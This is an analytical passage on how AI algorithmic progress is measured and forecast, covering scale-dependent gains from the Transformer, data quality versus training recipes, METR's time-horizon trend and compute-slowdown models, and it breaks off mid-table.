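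| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 2.6 is roughly the product of the measured 1.33 and the 2 assumed for mixture-of-experts. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the regression's, and the team suggests that better data and many small innovations may be among the reasons.

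These numbers come from the revised version of the study, but older ones still circulate. Earlier totals were 6,930-fold and more than 20,000-fold. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the study, gives the scale-dependent share as 91%.

If the results are right, developers of small models have gained far less from a decade of research than the largest labs have. At 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates that better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

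### Progress relative to what?

If a lab invents nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, with compute growing at the historical rate, its measured algorithmic progress will depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an analyst who compares its models with LSTMs will find that algorithms are improving by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An analyst who compares them with dense Transformers will find no improvement, because the advantage stays constant at 2-fold.

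Both analysts measured correctly, but only the second analyst's forecast is useful for a lab that stops buying chips. The first would predict another 63% next year, even though the lab has no new methods and its models would not improve. A rate of software progress is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with its reference model. When the reference is a decade old, part of the measured rate may come from compute growth.

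The direction of measurement matters too, as Anson Ho pointed out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. With curves like those above, the gain measured forward (old methods matching new ones) and the gain measured back (new methods matching old ones) are related by

$$\text{gain measured forward} = (\text{gain measured back})^{\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}}$$

The forward gain is larger whenever the new method has the steeper curve. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A Transformer would need about 1/220 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

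The forward figure measures progress at the frontier, and the backward figure measures catch-up. Scale dependence therefore makes frontier progress look faster than catch-up, while distillation makes it look slower.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The largest LSTMs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the headline result extends their curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's essay calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, and adds that the degree of scale dependence might change with scale.

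To test how much the result depends on the gap between the exponents, the team made the gap 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder test, which also changed the losses predicted for the models they had trained, gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In every case the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain, so the ranking of the causes is much more certain than the total.

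Poor tuning of the LSTMs could have distorted the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They chose learning rates separately for each type of model by testing eight values at each of 11 sizes, but kept other settings the same at every size. The LSTMs also learned only from connections within stretches of 32 tokens, whereas the Transformers could use all 128 tokens of each passage.

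Even a small tuning problem would greatly change the extrapolation. If better settings halved the compute that the largest LSTMs needed for a given loss but didn't help the smallest, the LSTM curve would be steeper. The Transformer's extrapolated advantage would then fall from about 1,300-fold to about 60-fold.

Research on optimizers shows that this kind of error is realistic. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. In its tests, the best ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Changing only the learning rate made a widely used AdamW baseline up to twice as efficient. Many claimed advantages over AdamW had come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a badly tuned old one.

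The advantage may also have shrunk because of poor tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, adjusted the settings systematically as models grew. The newer optimizers then kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were adjusted incorrectly. They note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. An innovation's value can therefore appear to depend on scale only because researchers tuned it better at one end of the range than at the other.

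The difference between LSTMs and Transformers is much larger than these effects. The study cites an experiment on speech data that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but another experiment, on machine translation, found little difference between architectures.

A stronger baseline would also shrink the gain. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern descendant of the LSTM does better than Transformers for a given amount of compute. Nobody had that design in 2012, so it does not change the historical comparison. But without the Transformer, researchers would probably have kept improving the LSTM, and the field would have lost less than the 352-fold gain suggests.

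Other evidence suggests that scale dependence matters more than the study found. The team assumed that mixture-of-experts models have the same 2-fold advantage at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage grows with compute, and predicts more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the study's total to nearly 12,000-fold. A commenter on the team's LessWrong summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argued that the advantage is 3-fold to 6-fold, depending on the design. Mixture-of-experts models need more text for each parameter in use, so comparing them with standard models trained on the same amount of text will underestimate their advantage. However, the theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which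 adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper.

The study stops in 2023, and the team ran no experiments on data, which may account for much of the progress. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes. Small models also tend to stop improving at a much lower level. No one has measured the gain from reinforcement learning across scales, as Gundlach's team did for Transformers, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

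### If compute stops growing

A scale-dependent innovation is still worth something at a fixed scale, so less than 88% of software progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Using the older figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with the 21,400-fold gain measured along the historical growth in compute. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, so progress would have been roughly half as fast.

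Most of the 155-fold gain comes from a single discovery, the Transformer, which labs cannot make again. Without the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the gain in the revised study is only 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year, compared with about 90% a year for a doubling every 13 months. A forecast for a world with fixed compute therefore depends mostly on whether researchers find another architecture as good as the Transformer, and the record has only one such discovery, which isn't enough to estimate how often they happen. The 9% is too low for software progress as a whole, since it leaves out data and all training after pretraining.

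One reader of the LessWrong summary thought the finding made rapid progress from software alone unlikely. Another replied that if two discoveries had produced 91% of the gains, nobody could know what a third would do.

A shortage of compute could also make new methods harder to find. An innovation that gives a 4-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP but a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 is easy to miss in small experiments, where a slightly better-tuned baseline can hide it. Josephson reports an earlier objection from Davidson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also pointed out that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at the scale of the largest models. Josephson answered that a leading lab's small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains.

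If Josephson is right, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding such innovations for a while, since it could still run experiments of that size. But it would not reach the larger scales at which other methods begin to help. Forethought describes possible improvements as a series of pools, each of which becomes accessible at a certain level of compute. Labs may have searched the early pools thoroughly and hardly touched the later ones. In that case, the past rate of discovery is a poor guide to progress at a fixed but very high level of compute, which could be slower or faster than before.

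The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that decline came from the growth of compute, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. A plan that tried to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow would be less effective, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious and researchers would need less skill and effort to find them.

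### How often labs measure their progress

The dispute matters most for predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve software faster and faster on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Many models of this process depend on a number *r*, which forecasters commonly estimate as

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

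In these models, an explosion occurs if *r* is greater than 1. Past growth in training compute raised the measured efficiency of scale-dependent algorithms, which may have inflated the numerator of *r*. Compute would barely grow during an explosion, so the true *r* would be lower than the estimate.

Davidson accepted this argument in November 2026 but replied that the error is probably small, because it depends on how much compute grows between measurements. He guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, comparing their new methods with their own recent ones. Once a lab has adopted mixture-of-experts, for example, the new and old methods in its next comparison both use it, so its growing advantage over dense models no longer counts as new progress.

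If compute grows fourfold a year, the Transformer's curve implies that its measured advantage over the LSTM rises by about 12% in three months, 58% in a year and nearly tenfold in five years. Frequent measurement would therefore remove most of the inflation, even for an innovation this dependent on scale. It can't correct estimates that cover a decade, such as the 22,000-fold total, so the problem remains for forecasters who calculate *r* from them.

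Davidson also gives a hypothetical example that spans a year, again with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should train a second model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If it would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model with its 2025 methods, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

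How much this correction matters depends on how close *r* is to 1. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold cuts the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter. That would lower an estimated *r* of 2 to about 1.5, and the model would still predict an explosion, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, and the model would no longer predict one. Epoch AI's essay describes the existing estimates as very uncertain and lying on both sides of 1, so a correction of this size could change the prediction.

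Davidson's reply also leaves open whether a lab with fixed compute would keep discovering new methods at the same rate. Labs could check his narrower claim, which is about how they measure the methods they already have. He asks companies to publish the results of training models with their newest methods at the previous year's scale, which would cost far less than training another frontier model.

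## Separating better data from better algorithms

A lab that used its newest methods to train a model at the previous year's scale would learn how much its software had improved, but not how much of the improvement came from better data. Most outside studies don't separate data from algorithms either, and often call everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

Gains from better data may slow sooner than gains from better algorithms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past gains in data quality came from discarding bad text and collecting more of what skilled people already know. Once AI systems surpass those people, developers will have nothing better to collect, and further gains will be harder. A forecast that extrapolates past "algorithmic progress" into that period could overestimate future gains if much of that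 progress came from better data.

### Millidge's argument

In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. In 2025, Millidge proposed that forecasters model three drivers (compute, algorithms and data) instead of two. He counted few purely algorithmic changes that had made a big difference in the previous three years or so. The main one was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which itself depended on having suitable tasks. He thought better data had a much larger effect than most of the other algorithmic changes, such as a new optimizer called Muon.

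Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge calls data "high-quality" when it closely matches the tasks people want models to do, which in practice are often the benchmarks. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Llama 2 may still contain more information about old internet forums, but models aren't tested on that subject.

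Labs pay for such data. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion. Their customers want questions with worked answers, written by doctors and other experts, and copies of popular websites on which models can practise.

Millidge was writing from experience and offered no measurements. The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also had more text, and training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute. The spending shows that labs value data, but not how much capability they get for the money. Millidge suggested a better test, in which an architecture from 2022 and one from 2025 would each be trained on data from both years, with the same compute for every run. He expected the datasets to matter more than the architectures.

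### Training every recipe on every dataset

Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained all seven recipes on all seven datasets. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and differ in details such as their optimizers and normalisation. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to find text that improves models.

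The historical record consists mostly of recipes paired with data from the same year, such as a 2019 recipe with 2019 data. The two dates are almost perfectly correlated, so a regression can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the data. In the grid of 49 combinations, each recipe appears once with each dataset, so the correlation is zero. An analyst can find the effect of a recipe by averaging its scores across all the datasets. The design also removes a confounder, which is that labs with good researchers tend to have both better recipes and better data.

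The training runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and amount of compute, Patel and Han tried several model sizes to find the best one. They ranked the finished models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss on each model's own training data, since some datasets are easier to predict than others. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain at the older version's score.

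| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain a year | Range | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× | 3.7× |
| Newer data | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× | 12.0× |
| Both | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | about 15× |

Patel and Han think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than these ranges, because they could tune only a few settings.

They also looked for interactions, meaning recipes that work especially well with particular data. At about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, they fitted a formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score. It explained 88% of the variation across the grid, so they concluded that the gains are mostly independent. The other 12% is a mixture of interactions and chance, which they can't separate because they trained each combination only once for this analysis.

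The gains overlap more when measured in compute than in points. Changing both the recipe and the data gives a gain of about 15-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied. Adding the same number of points to every score is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor only if, as compute grows, scores rise at the same steady rate for every combination of recipe and data.

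Suppose Patel and Han measured each gain separately, starting from the 2019 combination of data and recipe. Then the newer recipe is worth only about 1.25-fold to a developer who already has the 2025 data, and the newer data is worth about 4-fold to one who already has the 2025 recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for more than half of the joint gain in either order. Its share is 92% if it changes first and 52% if it changes second, for an average of 72%.

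Newer datasets and recipes were not always better. The Pile, released after OpenWebText, did much worse. Besides web pages, it contains medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The recipe from the open model GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, even though it had the lower loss on a fixed set of educational text.

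### Loss or benchmark scores

If a developer replaces random web pages in the training data with textbooks and worked solutions, the new model may be much better at answering questions but no better at predicting random web pages, and its loss on those pages could even rise. Conversely, adding Wikipedia articles will lower the loss on a test made from Wikipedia, whether or not the model becomes more useful.

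A better architecture, by contrast, helps a model learn from almost any text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that how a model's loss on one text predicts its loss on other texts and on tasks depends mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, optimizer settings and even a switch from Transformers to Mamba, a quite different architecture, had little effect. Two architectures with the same training data and the same loss should therefore do about equally well on tasks, which makes loss a reasonable way to compare algorithms. It is a poor way to compare data, because models trained on different data may have the same loss but perform differently on tasks.

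Better data raises benchmark scores, but so does data that resembles the test. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many ways of selecting web pages while keeping the training recipe fixed. One method trained a simple classifier on examples of good text and kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. The choice of examples greatly affected the average score on 22 tasks.

| Examples of good text given to the classifier | Average score |
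|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Instructions with responses, and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |

The best examples were requests followed by clear answers, much like the items in a benchmark. Li and colleagues checked whether their selected pages contained actual test questions. When they removed text that matched MMLU questions, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. So the model had not simply memorised the answers, but it may still have been trained on many similar questions.

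*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much practice on a test task can matter. Newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same pretraining compute. The researchers adjusted for practice by training the models on the task before testing them. Old and new models then followed the same scaling law, and the apparent software progress on that benchmark disappeared.

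If the same were true of the ten benchmarks that Patel and Han used, a developer with a 2019 dataset could get much of the 12-fold gain with a little practice on multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han could check this by giving all their models the same practice before testing. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that training one model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce very different scores, so the result would depend on which set they chose. Even MMLU's official training questions are a poor match for the test, since they focus on reading comprehension and the test covers general knowledge.

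Forecasters should count practice as progress when they predict how well models will do on tasks that labs train them for, but give it less weight when they predict how well models will do unfamiliar work.

### Does the Transformer leave room for data?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* appears to leave little for data to explain. Gundlach's team accounted for all but a factor of 6.5 of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression. An earlier version left a factor of about 3 unexplained, and one reader noted in an online discussion that, read naively, this would limit data's contribution over eleven years to about 3-fold.

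But the same reader saw that this argument is flawed because both studies measure loss. Gundlach's team trained and tested all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any benefit from better data. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, makes the same point about the regression in a reply to comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks better training data only slightly improves the prediction of a fixed text. One of Gundlach's coauthors replied to the reader that the team did not claim that data fills the gap, and that their results do not explain improvements in capability more broadly. The gap is therefore not an upper limit on how much data has improved performance on useful tasks, and it is not evidence for Millidge's view either.

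Gundlach and colleagues give a separate argument that better data played a modest role. They read the DataComp-LM results as showing a 10-fold efficiency gain for the best dataset, but differences of no more than 3-fold between most older web datasets. The main gains that Li and colleagues report are somewhat smaller than 10-fold. A model trained on their dataset matched Llama 2 7B's average on the 22 tasks with a seventh of the compute, and came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less. Data may not explain the whole saving, because Meta's training recipes also differed from theirs. In a cleaner comparison, they used the same recipe to train models on their own dataset and on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered one. The model trained on their dataset scored higher, 44.1 against 41.9, with half as much training.

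The 3-fold limit for older datasets is compatible with Patel and Han's 12-fold gain. Gundlach's team studied progress up to 2023, while DataComp-LM appeared in 2024 and UltraFineWeb in 2025, so much of the gain may have come after that period. Gundlach's team acknowledges that newer datasets could have a larger impact.

The two studies also cover different algorithms. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they chose the best model size for every combination, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach's team could explain, so Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain is comparable only to the remaining 12%. Their experiment shows that, for small models, data improved more than recipes did after the field had adopted the Transformer, but it doesn't show that data has mattered more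 than algorithms since 2012.

### What else people call algorithmic

Removing data still leaves a mixed category. Byrnes sorts what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Examples | How much it has added, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, better optimizers | Probably less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
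| Handling longer texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Substantial, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but of unknown size |
| New abilities | Reasoning, learning from human ratings, images, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

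The engineering is easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines that Anthropic uses its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, then buys more chips. The larger cluster spends more time moving data between chips, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as fast, and might call this algorithmic progress. But if the company had doubled its chips, an outsider who counts the operations used in training would find that compute had doubled, and that figure already includes the engineers' work. Multiplying it by 1.5 would overstate a twofold improvement as threefold.

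A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed published utilisation figures of 30% for a single Nvidia chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024. Utilisation changed little as clusters grew, presumably because of a great deal of engineering. Some of the recorded growth in compute is therefore the result of research labour. If a lab kept buying chips but stopped paying for this work, its training compute would grow more slowly than its stock of chips.

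Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes adds that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about the subject.

Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's score on the 22 tasks from DataComp-LM and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These are guesses made to fit the total, but he published them seven months before Patel and Han measured gains of 3.7-fold from recipes and 12-fold from data over nearly the same period.

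### From small models to the frontier

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP that the biggest recent models have reached or exceeded. They expect data quality to matter less at the larger scale. A small model can store little, so useless text takes up capacity needed for other information, while a large model has capacity to spare. Architecture may matter more than their results suggest, because many changes since 2019 were meant to stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Small runs rarely have those problems, so they benefit little from the changes.

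Large models also need more text than a strict filter leaves. Li and colleagues' dataset contains about 2 trillion tokens without exact duplicates, and about 1 trillion without near-duplicates. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. A developer who wants that much text must relax the filter or repeat the same pages many times, and either choice loses some of the gain from filtering.

On the other hand, good datasets seem to remain good as models grow, at least up to a point. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several scales. Scores from runs of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, twice Patel and Han's maximum, correlated at 0.89 with scores from runs using almost 300 times as much compute. Their final model, which came close to Llama 3 8B, used about 10^23 FLOP. This is good evidence that better data still helps at 10,000 times the scale of Patel and Han's experiment. It doesn't show that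 the gain stays as large, because the correlation can be high even if all the differences between datasets shrink.

Neither experiment covers the kinds of data that labs now spend the most on. Forethought distinguishes data quality from data coverage, which means adding examples of skills that the data lacked. Most of Patel and Han's datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, so they mainly tested quality. Frontier labs also pay for coverage. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to demonstrate how to build financial models.

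The largest omission is reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han think produced many of the gains of the past two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth rate of its capability index to April 2024, roughly when labs turned to this kind of training. The split between data and algorithms may not make sense for reinforcement learning. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that practice tasks would be useless without a method for learning from them, and that much synthetic data is itself the product of a better algorithm. If so, an experiment that tested each training method with each set of practice tasks would probably show much stronger interactions than Patel and Han found, and dividing credit between data and algorithms would be little help in predicting what would happen if one of them stopped improving.

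Ho still leans towards data as the explanation for recent progress at the frontier. In Epoch AI's essay, he notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Algorithms that help mainly at larger scales can't easily explain that, but better data can. He is unsure because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast software progress.

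If Ho is right, a cap on training compute would slow progress less than the results on scale-dependent algorithms suggest, since labs could keep improving their practice tasks. Forethought expects that going beyond the level of top human experts will slow progress once, but won't stop it from accelerating afterwards. Labs already use data close to that level in many areas, and if progress there has not slowed, even the one-time slowdown may be small.

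## Forecasting from a single trend instead of separate causes

Forecasters may not need to separate the effects of data, algorithms and compute. If all the drivers of AI progress have grown steadily for years, forecasters can plot capability against the date, fit a straight line and extend it. The date serves as a proxy for the drivers' combined growth, not as a cause of progress itself.

### When the date is enough

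The record of past models shows the combined effect of the drivers much more precisely than their separate effects. If the drivers grow at steady rates *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the strengths of their effects, the logarithm of capability rises each year by

$$a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + \dots$$

Forecasters need only the sum of the drivers' effects to extend the trend. The trend continues if every driver keeps growing at the same rate and having the same effect. It could also continue by luck, if one driver slows and another speeds up just enough to compensate.

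When the sum does change, the forecast error is small at first. Suppose time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and a slowdown in compute then halves the horizon's growth rate. After one year, the old trend overestimates the horizon by a factor of 1.8, which is less than the uncertainty in most single measurements. After five years, the factor is about 20.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas warned against using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. He objected that such equations describe how people behaved under the old policies, and that people change their behaviour when the policy changes. One of his examples was the link between inflation and unemployment. Higher inflation had tended to go with lower unemployment, but if a government kept inflation high on purpose, firms and workers would come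 to expect it, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

If a government capped the size of training runs, AI labs would probably adapt too, by moving chips from training to experiments. Past data on training compute and capability would then be a poor guide to the cap's effect, because they come from labs that had no reason to do this. A trend fitted to the date would be even less useful, since it contains no policy or driver that the forecaster could change. Under Lucas's argument, fitted trends can still predict well for years if the conditions behind them stay the same.

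### METR's trend

The best-known forecast of this kind extends METR's measurements of time horizon. Once METR has estimated each model's horizon *H*, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using the models that led the field when they came out:

$$\log_2 H = a + \frac{t}{T}$$

Here *t* is the release date and *T* is the doubling time. The line has only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *T*, and neither represents compute, data or anything else a lab controls.

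Kwa and colleagues reported the seven-month doubling time in the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). When they left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter but followed a similar trend.

An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at some date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where progress levels off. For the same reason, nobody can use the trend to predict a slowdown before it begins.

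In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but recent growth looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top right figure uses their old estimates.)

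Forecasters therefore have to choose how much of the past to include. On the revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025. Extending the longest trend by a year gives the best model a horizon of about 19 hours, compared with about 37 hours for the middle trend and 92 hours for the shortest. Forecasters who choose the shortest trend are making a judgment about causes, because they assume that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will last.

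Part of the speed-up came from changes to the test. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the revised tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of success rate also matters. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the faster trend, one reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap at 50% reliability but was on the existing trend line at 80%.

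Forecasts based on the trend and forecasts based on causes both have mixed records. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, because labs were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training much larger models. If those arguments had been right, horizons might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt judged that progress had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. In that case, a forecaster who ignored the causes and extended the earlier trend would have come closer.

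The long-run trend predicted progress less accurately the next year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra started from that trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released weeks later, was already about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

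She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress at the old pace. One new model therefore can't show that the trend has broken, which would take several models in a row on the same side of the trend line.

### A trend that is getting harder to measure

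METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less and that leading models could already do many of them. The revised set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, when METR published its warning about horizons above 16 hours, the best models had reached the range where the measurements depend on these few tasks.

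In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single trend. If the newest points are unreliable, forecasters could miss a real change in the pace of progress for months, or mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the pace.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they double.

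Errors that grow with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. They would finish faster, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data.

The trend may also not hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, he found that the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not matter much for forecasting growth, and METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June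 to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, the trend will predict test results well but be a poor guide to how much work AI can do.

### Adding compute back

To ask what happens if compute growth slows, a forecaster must put at least one cause back. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker do this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that time horizon depends only on effective compute, *AC*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Their contestable assumption that only research compute *E* limits the discovery of better algorithms takes this form:

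$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A larger λ means that extra research compute helps more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

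where *g* stands for a growth rate. While compute grows as fast as it has been, algorithms approach this steady rate within months.

If labs also divide their compute between training and research in constant proportions, both uses grow at the same rate as the total, *g*. The growth rate of time horizon is then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The forecaster does not have to estimate ε, λ and β separately, because the record gives their combined effect:

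$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

The three researchers estimated the ratio from OpenAI's history between 2018 and 2025. For later years, they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
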